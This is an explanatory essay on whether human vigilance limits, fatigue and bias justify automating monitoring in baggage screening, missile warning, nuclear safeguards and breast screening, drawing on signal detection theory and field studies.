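# Human cognitive limits as a reason to automate high-stakes monitoring

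## Why are human limits given as a reason to automate monitoring?

In a monitoring task, someone watches a stream of information for a long time to notice rare but important events. Airport security officers watch X-ray images of bags, nuclear inspectors watch surveillance video, and military crews watch the output of missile-warning satellites. Psychologists, who also call these vigilance tasks, have studied them in the laboratory since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for occasional irregular steps and found that they caught fewer as the session went on. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of research in *The vigilance decrement* and call this decline ubiquitous, but they find no agreement on what exactly goes wrong in the watcher.

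Besides struggling to watch for long periods, people lose sleep, work through the night, miss things they rarely see, and interpret ambiguous signs according to what they expect. Software doesn't get bored or sleepy, so these weaknesses have become a standard reason for automating monitoring. The argument has several steps, though it can look too obvious to need defending, and evidence for one step often doesn't support the next.

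### Two posts

Airport security screeners look at an X-ray image of each bag and decide whether to let it through or send it for a second search. When passenger flow is high, this takes three to five seconds per image on average, according to *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*. European rules require screeners to take a break or switch to another task after 20 minutes. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) followed 41 screeners at an international airport through 2,376 sessions and 436,512 images, or about 180 images per session. In roughly one image in 45, the software had inserted a fictional weapon, bomb or other forbidden item, a practice called threat image projection. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback on their work, according to *How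 Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

Buser and colleagues could trace the 20-minute rule only to an airport security expert, who told them that it probably came from laboratory vigilance studies, where performance often dropped after about 15 minutes. The rule sets the work rota at every airport in the European Union, but it was not derived from research on baggage and seems to be based on how people perform when watching simple signals in a laboratory.

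Missile-warning officers at Buckley Space Force Base, outside Denver, work in a room full of screens, using satellites that detect the infrared heat of a launch anywhere on Earth. When there is a launch, someone calls out the country and the rest of the crew repeat it. In a drill described in the BBC's *Sparring in space*, the call was "Launch Yemen!" The crew then work out what kind of missile it is and where it will land, and pass on the warning. About 25 people were working on the floor at the time of C4ISRNET's *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* (2021), which recounts the night in January 2020 when Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq. The missiles were in the air for about six minutes, and no siren or flashing red light went off in Colorado.

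The pace has increased since then. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026), an official profile of one officer, describes a crew that tracked nearly 200 missiles during Iran's attack of October 2024. The equipment is also changing. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force has retired the last two satellites of its Defense Support Program and is preparing to field a new warning system.

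Launches are common at this post, though they are rarely aimed at Americans and none has been a nuclear attack. The squadron had counted about 1,000 missiles in 2020 when its commander spoke to C4ISRNET. The officer therefore seldom struggles to see that something is there. The hard part is identifying it and working out what the other side means by it, often within minutes. This is adversarial assessment, or judging what an opponent is doing or intends from incomplete and possibly deceptive signs. A screener mostly has to find things, so evidence about one job may have little bearing on the other.

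### The argument and the people who make it

Spelled out, the case for automation goes like this:

1. People who monitor err in systematic ways under repetition, fatigue and bias.
2. Machines do not share these failings.
3. The errors that machines bring are fewer, or cheaper.
4. So machines should take over the task.

Experiments on long watches, sleep loss, rare targets and biased judgment test only whether people err systematically. Even conclusive proof that they do would not justify buying a detector that performs worse than a tired human. Whether machines escape the same failings depends on how engineers build and train them. Evaluators have to measure the machine's own errors on realistic material, where true targets are so scarce that even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms, and they also have to test the people who supervise it. Only a comparison of whole systems, with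 and without automation, bears directly on whether monitoring should be automated.

Few of the people who cite human limits reach that conclusion. In *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command*, Rautenbach (2022) accepts that human operators are biased and make mistakes, "especially when completing repetitive tasks or assessing adversarial moves", and describes the early-warning analyst's job as both taxing and boring. Rautenbach also grants that machine learning could reduce close calls caused by human error, bias and fatigue, but rejects the rest of the argument on the grounds that machine learning has technical flaws of its own and people come to trust machines too much, which together make it more likely that someone uses a nuclear weapon by mistake.

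Rautenbach cites the security scholar James Johnson for the claim about error, bias and fatigue. Johnson's *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* makes the same claim in a single sentence, which cites a 2016 blog post, a "cheat sheet" of cognitive biases. None of these three sources measured how often warning crews err, or why, though the claim may well be true.

Johnson is the more sceptical of the two about what machines would fix. People supply the data and the assumptions behind a decision tool, so Johnson expects the tool to keep their biases. This objection works much better for bias than for fatigue, since computers don't get tired. Johnson's other main worry is that the machine would make errors of its own. Nobody has data from real nuclear attacks, so engineers would have to train a warning system almost entirely on simulations, and false alarms would probably rise without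 human judgment as a backstop. In a shorter version for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Johnson adds that keeping a human in the loop would not solve the problem, because people tend to defer to a machine that is usually right. Johnson reasoned through these claims rather than testing them, and did so in 2020, when the impressive systems were programs that played Go and StarCraft. The forecasts about what AI can do are now dated, but the shortage of real attacks to learn from remains.

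The argument takes a more modest form in nuclear safeguards, the checks by which inspectors verify that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Much of this work is dull. *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology*, by Wagman and Nicula-Golovei, reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had more than 1,300 surveillance cameras running in 2021. Inspectors have to review what these cameras record. For *Hey Inspecta! An AI-Enabled Smart Assistant for International Nuclear Safeguards Inspections*, Smartt, Gastelum and colleagues (2021) interviewed eight former inspectors and people with closely related experience about which tasks were most challenging, tedious or prone to error. Surveillance review was at the top of their list. These eight interviews show that experienced people find the work tedious, but they don't measure how often inspectors make mistakes.

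The IAEA and the European Commission want machines to relieve people of repetitive work. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, the summary of a 2025 workshop, says that AI can make up for human limits such as memory, but rules out letting it replace inspectors or recommend conclusions. It also lists errors that AI introduces, including plausible answers that are completely wrong and distortions inherited from bad training data. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes a similar approach at the European Commission, where new software picks out the stretches of video worth reviewing and inspectors decide what they mean. This argument for automation doesn't require machines to be better judges than people, only to be good at filtering out hours of uneventful footage.

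The Pentagon's current interest in automation rests on the speed and volume of data rather than on analysts' fatigue or bias. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a request to industry for software that would merge radar, video, satellite images and intelligence reports, and show the result within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably within two. The stated aim is to find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". The alerts would go to an analyst, to a system that a person merely oversees, or straight into automated processes. Even a rested, impartial analyst couldn't merge those streams in two seconds, so the Pentagon's case neither depends on the research on fatigue and bias nor supports it.

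### Four limits that need separating

"Repetition, fatigue and bias" is a loose phrase, and it runs together things that have different causes and different remedies.

Time on task, the number of minutes since the watch began, can impair even a well-rested person, and the European 20-minute rule addresses it. Fatigue here means tiredness from lost sleep, the hour of the day or long work, and it can be present from the first minute of the watch. Nowakowski's *Fighting fatigue propels mission forward* reports a survey at Buckley that equated the fatigue of missile-warning crews late in their shifts with a blood alcohol reading of 0.08, the usual American limit for drivers. The base switched from 12-hour shifts that rotated every four days to 8-hour shifts that rotated every 40 days.

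Rarity is a separate problem because people tend to miss more of the targets that do appear when the share of cases containing a target (the prevalence) is very low. Rest does not make bombs more common at airports, so airports show screeners images of fictional ones. Pace also matters. A screener who misses more after 40 minutes may be facing a longer queue, so Buser and colleagues measure task load, the number of images a screener judges per minute, separately from time on task.

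Bias can mislead a watcher who is rested and attentive. In the days before Iran's attack in January 2020, the crew at Buckley had been planning for Iranian retaliation. Their mission commander told C4ISRNET that when the missiles appeared, they "knew immediately" that this was the threat they had been waiting for. They were right, and the expectation probably saved time. But if a sensor had been faulty, the same expectation would have pushed them towards the wrong answer just as quickly.

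At a real post these limits occur together. An officer at four in the morning, ten hours into a shift and watching for something that has never happened, is subject to all of them. A log that records only misses can't be used to tell which limit caused them. The cause matters to the case for automation because most of these limits can be remedied without a new machine, through breaks, better rotas and projected threats. Automation therefore has to outperform a human post with these improvements, because outperforming a neglected post is weaker evidence for automating.

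### Two ways to miss more targets

Suppose a screener catches 84% of the threats at the start of a session and 69% at the end. The screener may still be just as good at seeing them, and signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, explains how.

Each bag leaves the screener with some amount of evidence that it holds a threat. Harmless bags vary (a hairdryer can look a bit like a gun), dangerous bags produce more evidence on average, and the two ranges overlap. The screener reports a target whenever the evidence passes some threshold, the criterion. If the bag does hold a threat, the report is a hit, and failing to report it is a miss. A report on a harmless bag is a false alarm. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from dangerous bags and the average from harmless ones, in standard deviations. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger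 (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, give the formula:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 84% becomes +1 and 16% becomes −1.

Now put the harmless average at 0 and the dangerous average at 2, so that d′ is 2, and put the criterion at 1. Dangerous bags lie on average one standard deviation above the criterion, and 84% of them pass it. Harmless bags lie one below, and 16% pass. Several different changes bring the hits down to 69%:

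| What happens to the screener | d′ | Criterion | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the session | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Demands more evidence | 2 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Tells the bags apart less well | 1.5 | 1 | 69% | 16% |
| Stops looking 18% of the time | 2 | 1 | 69% | 13% |

The stricter screener can still tell threats from harmless bags as well as before. This screener now sends 7 of every hundred harmless bags to be searched instead of 16, but misses more threats. The less sensitive screener misses just as many threats without any drop in false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht's (2025) central complaint about vigilance research, in *Beyond detection rate*, is that most studies report only hits, which cannot separate the two cases. They add that lost sensitivity normally raises false alarms. In the table false alarms stay at 16% because the criterion stays at a fixed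 distance from the harmless average. A screener who kept it halfway between the two averages would have 77% hits and 23% false alarms. False alarms don't fall in either case, whereas a stricter criterion always lowers them.

The bottom row of the table shows a possibility that Klein and Feltmate take seriously. Someone who looks away or daydreams for part of the session reports nothing during that time, so hits and false alarms both fall. With those figures, the formula gives a d′ of about 1.6 and a slightly stricter criterion. The lower d′ would look like a decline in the screener's ability to tell targets from non-targets, when in fact the screener was not paying attention for part of the session.

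A study that demonstrates lost sensitivity makes a stronger case for automation than one in which people only became more reluctant to raise the alarm. An employer can change people's criterion for raising the alarm, as Sterchi and colleagues did with 31 professional screeners by instruction alone, but lost sensitivity has no such easy remedy.

The measurements are often too weak to show whether a watcher has become stricter or less sensitive. If sensitivity (d′) is 4 and the criterion is 3, the watcher detects 84% of targets and raises a false alarm on about one in 740 harmless items. Over a watch with 500 harmless items, the experimenter expects less than one false alarm, and either change would leave that expectation below one. Skinner and Giesbrecht argue that many classic vigilance tasks have this defect.

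In baggage screening, d′ measures how well a screener tells dangerous bags from harmless ones, but its formula assumes that the evidence varies equally for both. Sterchi and colleagues had 124 security officers rate their confidence in each decision. From the ratings, they estimated that evidence from dangerous bags varies about twice as much, perhaps because some forbidden items are far harder to recognise than others. In that case, d′ rises when a screener starts to require stronger evidence before flagging a bag, even if the screener's ability hasn't changed. If the screener's ability also declined, d′ could stay the same. Sterchi and colleagues recommend always reporting a second measure that allows for the unequal variation.

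A machine also needs a criterion, and somebody has to choose it. For a bag scanner, a criterion that misses fewer weapons causes more needless searches. In missile warning the stakes are higher, and governments weigh them differently. According to Johnson, Chinese planners worry most about mistaking a nuclear weapon for a non-nuclear one, while Americans generally worry more about the reverse. Two countries could install the same detector, set it differently, and get very different numbers of misses and false alarms, so anyone who promises that automation will reduce errors has to specify which kind.

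## Do people detect less the longer they watch?

The oldest evidence that watchers fail systematically comes from the Second World War. In 1943 Norman Mackworth set out to learn why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), a review of the field, Mackworth examined the operators' working conditions and then recreated them in a laboratory. Observers watched a thin line step round a blank white background like the hand of a clock, and had to report the occasional jumps of two steps at once. Detection dropped steeply in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and then more slowly.

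The Royal Air Force had noticed a similar decline among working operators. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1944 report in which detection fell after 30 minutes for crews hunting submarines and after 45 minutes for crews searching for aircraft. The report was brief and didn't give the number of operators. Mackworth recommended watches of no more than half an hour.

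The decline is moderate. Klein and Feltmate reprint curves from three early laboratories, where observers caught between two thirds and 85% of the signals at the start and between half and three quarters after 80 to 120 minutes.

Early research also found several ways to reduce this decline without automating the monitoring. In Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call during the watch, half an hour's rest, or telling observers how well they were doing reduced or removed the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In 1958, the psychologist Jenkins interrupted watchers for 30 seconds every five minutes, and their decline shrank markedly.

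### Seeing less or reporting less?

For about 15 years, most researchers counted only hits. Klein and Feltmate recount that in 1963 two teams measured sensitivity (how well watchers could tell signals from non-signals) separately from the criterion (how much evidence they needed before reporting one), and reached opposite conclusions. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that watchers kept their sensitivity but became more reluctant to report. However, hits didn't fall in their experiment, so there was no decline for a stricter criterion to explain. Jane Mackworth and Taylor had observers watch a continuously moving clock hand for occasional pauses, and found that sensitivity fell. It fell even when observers had to choose between alternatives, a task in which readiness to report is irrelevant.

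Broadbent and Gregory ran another experiment in 1965 with a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds and was sometimes slightly brighter. They asked for a confidence rating after every flash and again found no loss of sensitivity.

Whether sensitivity falls over time depends partly on the event rate, the number of items (targets and non-targets together) that appear per minute. Jane Mackworth found that sensitivity to brighter flashes fell when the flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman had people listen for a slightly louder tone among identical tones, at either 15 or 30 a minute. Sensitivity fell only at the faster rate. When the task was to hear a tone inside a burst of noise, sensitivity didn't fall at either rate. Judging loudness requires comparing each tone with a memory of the last one, and Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity falls when people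 have to make such comparisons quickly. Listeners' criterion for reporting a target became stricter in all four conditions.

In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority, including many that Parasuraman's rule would have excluded. Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that this kind of measurement can be misleading, because modern vigilance tasks produce very few false alarms from the start. If people become more reluctant to report a signal, only their hits can fall noticeably, and this lowers d′, the measure of sensitivity, even if their actual sensitivity hasn't changed.

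Thomson and colleagues tested whether people really lose sensitivity as they watch or just adopt a stricter criterion, becoming less willing to report a target. They asked people to watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, some of the other words were lures, naming creatures that don't have four legs, and these tempted people into false alarms. Sensitivity appeared to decline when the researchers grouped all non-targets together, but not when they compared the targets with the lures alone. The shift to a stricter criterion appeared in both analyses. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the older literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree that rejecting lost sensitivity entirely goes too far.

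A watcher may also stop paying attention. Jerison and Pickett suggested this in 1963, but researchers took decades to separate inattention from the other explanations. In 2021 McCarley and Yamani varied the strength of the signals, because someone who has become less sensitive, or more cautious about reporting a signal, mostly misses faint ones, whereas someone who is daydreaming also misses obvious ones. They found evidence of lower sensitivity, greater caution and more lapses of attention. But when Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method to a larger set of data, lapses accounted for what had looked like lost sensitivity. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites later work that supported only the changes in caution and lapses.

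On balance, the evidence therefore points to the kinds of decline that are easier to fix. Supervisors can ask for a looser criterion, and an interruption can refocus a wandering mind. Some of the added strictness may be sensible. Craig reanalysed 30 published studies in 1978 and argued that people start out expecting more targets than there are, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. They miss more targets as a result, which is hard to describe as exhaustion.

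### What might cause the decline

According to resource theory, paying attention uses up a limited mental resource, so performance should fall fastest when items come quickly or are hard to tell apart, and rest should restore it. Experiments often support these predictions, but nobody has identified the resource. Some researchers have proposed glucose, yet low blood sugar hasn't reliably impaired sustained attention. The telephone call that improved performance in Mackworth's experiment is also unlikely to have replenished a depleted resource.

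According to underload theory, detection declines because people get bored. The task needs so little attention that they do it mindlessly or think about something else, so the decline should be worst when the least is happening. Experimenters have improved performance by making tasks more varied or engaging, which supports the theory. The two theories could both be right, one when mental load is low and the other when it is high. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes a study that found a decline at low and high mental load but none in between, though a later study didn't reproduce the pattern.

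Other theories explain the decline as a change in how people use their effort. In the resource-control theory, the supply of attention stays constant, but people gradually lose control of it and it drifts to their own thoughts. In Rubinstein's dynamic-allocation theory (2020), which was designed for inspection work, inspectors conserve their mental resources by spending less time on each item and becoming less inclined to report a target.

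These theories make different predictions about speed and false alarms. Resource theory doesn't explain why a depleted inspector would work faster. Under dynamic allocation, hits, false alarms and inspection times should all fall together, especially when the workload is heavy. Underload theory instead predicts that quiet periods are the most dangerous. In ordinary vigilance experiments, people usually get slower as they miss more, but in simulated baggage inspection they tend to get faster.

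### Is there a biological limit?

Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) make a stronger claim than any of these theories in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, arguing that the brain's structure makes perfect vigilance impossible. Attention pulses several times a second, the brain networks behind it fluctuate, a different network supports daydreaming, and some nerve cells need periodic recovery. Elite soldiers and experienced meditators can concentrate for unusually long periods, but they lapse too. Sharpe and Tyndall conclude that training and willpower won't solve the problem and that designers should consider giving continuous watching to machines. At a swimming pool, for example, software would watch for possible drownings and a lifeguard would judge whether a motionless swimmer was in trouble or holding their breath.

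Neither people nor machines can watch perfectly, so the choice between them should depend on how many targets each misses. The brain rhythms might explain why people miss targets at all, but not why they miss more later, because attention pulses in the first minute of a watch just as it does in the sixtieth.

The time limits that Sharpe and Tyndall cite also vary widely by job. Lifeguards deteriorate within 10 minutes, while operators in industrial process control last up to 45. If biology sets a ceiling, how soon people reach it seems to depend on the task. And if a short interruption restores attention, as it did in the early experiments, a limit on unbroken attention is a reason to try interrupting people before replacing them.

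Animal studies suggest that biology plays a part in the decline in detection over time. Klein and Feltmate describe jumping spiders whose detection declined over about 12 minutes, much as human detection did in the same study. Caffeine reduced the spiders' decline. Dolphins kept detecting target sounds for at least 120 hours, probably because they can sleep with half of the brain at a time. Humans can't do that, but that doesn't mean half an hour at a screen is too long for them.

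The psychologist Peter Hancock has objected to the whole line of research because, in his view, experimenters produce the decline themselves by forcing people to keep watch in an artificial and pointless task. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* answers that drivers of automated cars also detect fewer critical events over time in realistic conditions, as do people in surveillance and military monitoring tasks.

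Sharpe has since become more cautious. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, call the existence of a hard limit "an open empirical question" and accept that laboratory results don't always carry over to work. They still think the evidence is strong enough to change how employers design jobs, and they cite a review that found declines within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear and air traffic settings. Studies of people doing their actual jobs, with real targets or realistic substitutes, are the best way to judge between these positions.

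### Two million-case tests in cancer screening

The largest tests by far come from breast screening. In England, two experts examine each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed the mammograms of 1,069,566 women, read by 360 experts, from a trial that began in 2012 at 46 screening centres. The software logged the time of every decision, so the researchers could count how many cases an expert had read since the last pause of at least 20 minutes. They used only the first expert's decisions, because the second could often see what the first had decided. To find missed cancers, they looked for those discovered within three years of the screening.

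The experts recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session, 3.69% at the 100th case and 3.24% at the 200th. Their average time per woman also fell, from 74 seconds to 55. But the share of cancers they found did not change by a statistically significant amount. Most experts took more than two hours to read 200 cases, which is longer than Mackworth's watch, and the faster ones took more than one hour.

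Easier cases coming later can't explain the fall in recalls. In one arm of the trial, the two experts read the same cases in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went along. The researchers also compared sessions of similar length, in case experts who recalled few women tended to choose long sessions, and the pattern remained.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that there was no significant vigilance decrement, but this does not show that there was none. They estimate that the odds of an expert detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 with every five additional cases (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, this compounds to a fall in the odds of about 8%, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. The data are compatible with no decline, but also with one large enough to matter to a screening programme.

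A Norwegian study did find a decline. In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. They estimated performance at different positions in a batch, meaning a run of readings without a pause of 15 minutes or more, and adjusted for time of day, day of the week and differences between radiologists. In the table, a false alarm means that one radiologist flagged a healthy woman's images, which leads to a discussion between colleagues but not necessarily to a recall. Test sensitivity is the share of cancers found.

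| Position in the batch | Cancers flagged per 1,000 readings | False alarms | Test sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 4.0 | 5.4% | 88.6% |
| 60th | 3.9 | 4.9% | 87.7% |
| 100th | 3.8 | 4.6% | 86.9% |
| 200th | 3.6 | 3.9% | 84.8% |

The drop from 4.0 to 3.6 cancers per 1,000 is 10%, close to the 8% that the English estimate implies. The two studies' results therefore differ much less than their conclusions do. The Norwegian study had nearly three times as many readings, which probably helps explain why only its result was statistically significant.

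The Norwegian figures give a d′ of 2.83 at the 10th case and 2.80 at the 200th, so the radiologists could still tell cancers from healthy tissue almost as well as before and had mainly become less willing to flag anything. If cancers vary more in how suspicious they look than healthy breasts do, as dangerous bags do compared with harmless ones, d′ could hide a small real loss of this ability. Compared with the 10th case, radiologists at the 200th raised 15 fewer false alarms per 1,000 readings and flagged 0.4 fewer cancers, or about 37 false alarms avoided for each cancer not flagged. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how often the second radiologist catches what the first one missed.

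Both studies have weaknesses in how they count. Backmann and colleagues could identify a miss only when the other radiologist flagged the same woman, so their count leaves out cancers that both overlooked. Norwegian staff also seem to have sometimes moved suspicious cases to the front of the queue. Radiologists flagged 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings in the first three positions, compared with 3.8 beyond the 66th. Backmann and colleagues excluded those three positions from their estimates, but any suspicious cases moved to fourth or fifth place would still make the later readings look worse. The English study caught more of the misses by following women for three years, though it would not have counted cancers in women who moved abroad or cancers the registry failed to report.

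### Airport screeners and the busy checkpoint

Security screeners have a similar task, with less time for each image. In Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger's *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020), screeners inspected simulated cabin baggage for an hour. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes and the other worked without breaks. Detection performance didn't decline in either group, and breaks didn't improve it, though they made the work less distressing.

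Earlier evidence from a working airport is less reassuring. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) used threat image projection to follow screeners for up to 30 minutes. According to Buser and colleagues' account of the study, the hit rate stayed level when the pace was slow. When screeners judged more than 5.4 images a minute, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, so the miss rate roughly doubled, from 6% to 13%.

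In a four-month field study published in 2023, Buser and colleagues let 22 baggage screeners work for up to an hour at a time, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. Over the whole study, the first group detected 85.5% of the fictional threats and the second 85.7%. Within the longer sessions, the detection rate fell over time only when the task load was high. At every level of load, screeners worked slightly faster and sent slightly fewer bags for a second search as the session went on.

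Two of the theories don't explain this pattern well. Boredom should have hurt performance most in the quiet sessions, and screeners who were running out of some resource shouldn't have sped up. Buser and colleagues therefore favour dynamic allocation, in which people save effort by looking for less time and reporting less often. The mammography results fit this theory, since those experts also sped up and raised fewer false alarms.

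However, some of the misses that Buser and colleagues attribute to high workload may come from screeners who chose to rush, since a long queue and rushing both raise the number of images judged per minute.

The study also provides less evidence about a full hour than its design suggests, because screeners could stop early and the average session in the longer group lasted 35 minutes. Screeners said the work became difficult after about 39 minutes and that the ideal session would last about 32. People who can stop when tired tend to work longer on good days, which makes long sessions look safer than they would be if an employer imposed them. The same caution applies to the English mammogram readers, who chose their own breaks.

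Differences between screeners explained 9.9% of the variation in whether a fictional threat was caught, while time on task, task load, the date and the hour of the day together explained 1.8%. Airports may therefore reduce misses more by choosing and training screeners well than by carefully scheduling their time at the screen.

### Why work differs from the laboratory

The most convincing explanation is that experts reading mammograms control the pace. Mackworth's double jump was so brief that an observer who blinked or daydreamed missed it for good. A mammogram stays on the screen until the expert makes a decision, so a five-second lapse only delays that decision by five seconds. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues write that a huge laboratory literature led to the wrong prediction about mammography, but the error was in applying experiments on brief signals to images that stay on the screen.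 According to Klein and Feltmate, Broadbent had already concluded in 1971 that detections don't decline when the signals stay in view.

Baggage screening falls between the two. European screeners in the field study had at most 20 seconds per image, and a queue of passengers puts pressure on them to use less. This would explain why their hits didn't decline at a comfortable pace but did at a fast one. Pace can't be the whole explanation. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also mention a study of 16 radar operators that mixed simulated aircraft into live air traffic and found no decline, even though the operators can't make the traffic wait.

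Expertise probably helps. The English readers each examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and experts can get a general impression that something is wrong in as little as a quarter of a second, so they may be able to shorten their search without losing much accuracy. But experience doesn't protect people in every job, since Sharpe and Tyndall report that experienced lifeguards get worse as quickly as inexperienced ones.

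Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also offer the stakes as an explanation, since radiologists know that a missed signal could kill someone and volunteers in an experiment know that it won't. There is little evidence for this explanation, though it is a natural one. Mackworth's observers did no better when he urged them to concentrate, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that rewards help only briefly.

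Field studies could also miss a real decline. Laboratory researchers know about every target because they put it there, whereas airports know only about the fictional threats, some of which look artificial. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, found that data on fictional threats can be a valid measure of how well screeners detect real ones, but recommends about 100 fictional threats per screener for a reliable result. The field study also couldn't show whether screeners had lost sensitivity, because it recorded how many bags they rejected but not how many of those bags were harmless.

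### The 20-minute limit, and breaks in general

European screeners who reach the 20-minute limit either rest for 10 minutes or move to another job at the checkpoint, such as searching bags by hand or helping passengers prepare their luggage. Many airports are moving the X-ray work into separate, quieter rooms, and longer sessions would reduce the time screeners lose walking back and forth. Buser argues that regulators could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes.

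The evidence supports a longer limit for quiet and average periods, but not for busy ones, where Meuter and Lacherez found the sharpest fall in detection between the 20th and 30th minute, which a longer limit would add. A limit based on the number of images per minute would fit the findings better than a fixed one. Buser and colleagues argue that avoiding high load would barely change the overall hit rate at the airport they studied, since only 15% of images came at such times. That is a fair point about averages, but the hit rate at busy times matters more than those times' share of images suggests, because an attacker can choose to arrive at the busiest hour.

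In breast screening, the two research teams give different advice. Backmann and colleagues think their results might support batches of about 60 to 70 readings. They note that European guidelines from 2006 warned that performance deteriorates after 30 to 40 minutes, based mainly on expert opinion. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues would let experts read up to 200 cases without interruption if they wish.

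Compulsory breaks would have a drawback here that they don't have on Mackworth's clock. After a pause of 20 minutes or more, English experts went back to recalling about 4.7% of women, and after a night away from the screen about 5%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues calculate that, in a programme that screens 2 million women a year, the gap between the recall rate at the start of a session and the rate at the 200th case amounts to 28,400 recalls. More breaks would mean more healthy women called back for tests, with a gain in detected cancers that is indistinguishable from zero in the English data. A programme that accepts the Norwegian estimate and wants to find those cancers could ask its readers to apply a looser criterion late in a session, which would bring back some of the false alarms without the lost time.

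Breaks are therefore a sensible alternative to automation mainly where detection falls over time, which seems to happen when signals are brief or watchers can't set their own pace. Breaks also require fewer extra staff if people can swap jobs. A post that gives its watchers 10 idle minutes after every 20 minutes of watching needs 50% more people, whereas checkpoint screeners can spend their breaks from watching on other work the checkpoint already needs done.

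Nuclear inspectors reviewing stored surveillance video have an easier task because they can pause the footage. Missile-warning officers have to detect a launch as it happens, so their watch is more like Mackworth's. None of these field studies examined missile-warning crews, however, and a large crew can rotate its watchers. But rotation within a shift can't fix the condition people arrive in, particularly if they have slept badly or are working through the night.

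## What do lost sleep, night work and long shifts add?

A tired watcher can miss things from the first minute of a watch, before the vigilance decrement sets in. Two biological processes largely determine how sleepy the watcher is. *Assessing Fatigue Risk in FAA Air Traffic Operations* (2024), which three sleep scientists wrote for the FAA, the US aviation agency, describes both.

Sleepiness depends on two processes. The first is a pressure to sleep, which builds with every hour awake and falls during sleep. The second is the body clock, a cluster of brain cells that takes its timing from light. It promotes waking most strongly in the hours just before a person's usual bedtime, and sleep most strongly between about 3 and 6 a.m. In the evening, people therefore don't feel much of the pressure that has built up over the day. By 4 a.m., both processes are making the person on watch sleepy. The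 clock also makes it hard to sleep early in the evening before a night shift, because the drive to stay awake is then near its peak.

Sleepy people perform well for a short time and then lose concentration, sometimes because they have fallen asleep for a few seconds without meaning to. Researchers usually count these lapses with a simple reaction-time test, the psychomotor vigilance task. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues, 2020) uses a version in which a red circle appears at random intervals of one to ten seconds, and the person presses a key as fast as possible. A response that takes more than half a second usually counts as a lapse. Van Dongen and Dinges (2005) describe an experiment in which 13 people took a 10-minute test of this kind every two hours while staying awake for 88 hours. In such experiments, lapses increase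 with the hours awake but also depend on the time of day, so a person who hasn't slept may do better at noon than they did at five that morning.

The red circle is unmistakable, so the test measures whether people are paying attention, not whether they can tell a bomb from a hairdryer. Lapses in attention should do the most damage when signals are brief. But a tired reader can still misread an image that stays on the screen, because sleep loss also impairs judgment, memory and visual perception. According to the FAA panel, tired people often sacrifice accuracy for speed when they would do better to slow down.

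### Comparisons with alcohol

Dawson and Reid (1997), in *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, found that moderate fatigue impaired people more than the legal limit of alcohol did. A study for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau kept 39 transport workers and soldiers awake for 28 hours, and also tested them after measured doses of alcohol, using Mackworth's clock among other tests. After 17 to 19 hours awake, which a person who gets up at seven in the morning reaches between midnight and 2 a.m., they did as badly on some tests as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, or worse.

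Staying awake longer does more harm. The FAA panel equates 20 to 24 hours awake with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 to 0.10%. *Effects of stimulant drugs on actual and simulated driving* reviews road tests in which drivers who had missed a night's sleep weaved in their lane about as much as drivers with a level of 0.08%. Many of the sleep-deprived drivers were too tired to finish the drive.

These equivalences are rough. Falleti, Maruff and colleagues (2003), in *Qualitative similarities in cognitive impairment associated with 24 h of sustained wakefulness*, objected that earlier comparisons used unsuitable statistics to measure changes in performance and hadn't properly accounted for practice, since people improve at a test they take repeatedly. The effect of hours awake is also hard to separate from that of the time of day. Someone who gets up at seven and stays up for 20 hours takes the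 last test at three in the morning, so the result combines both causes of sleepiness. None of these studies show how many more weapons or missiles a tired person would miss.

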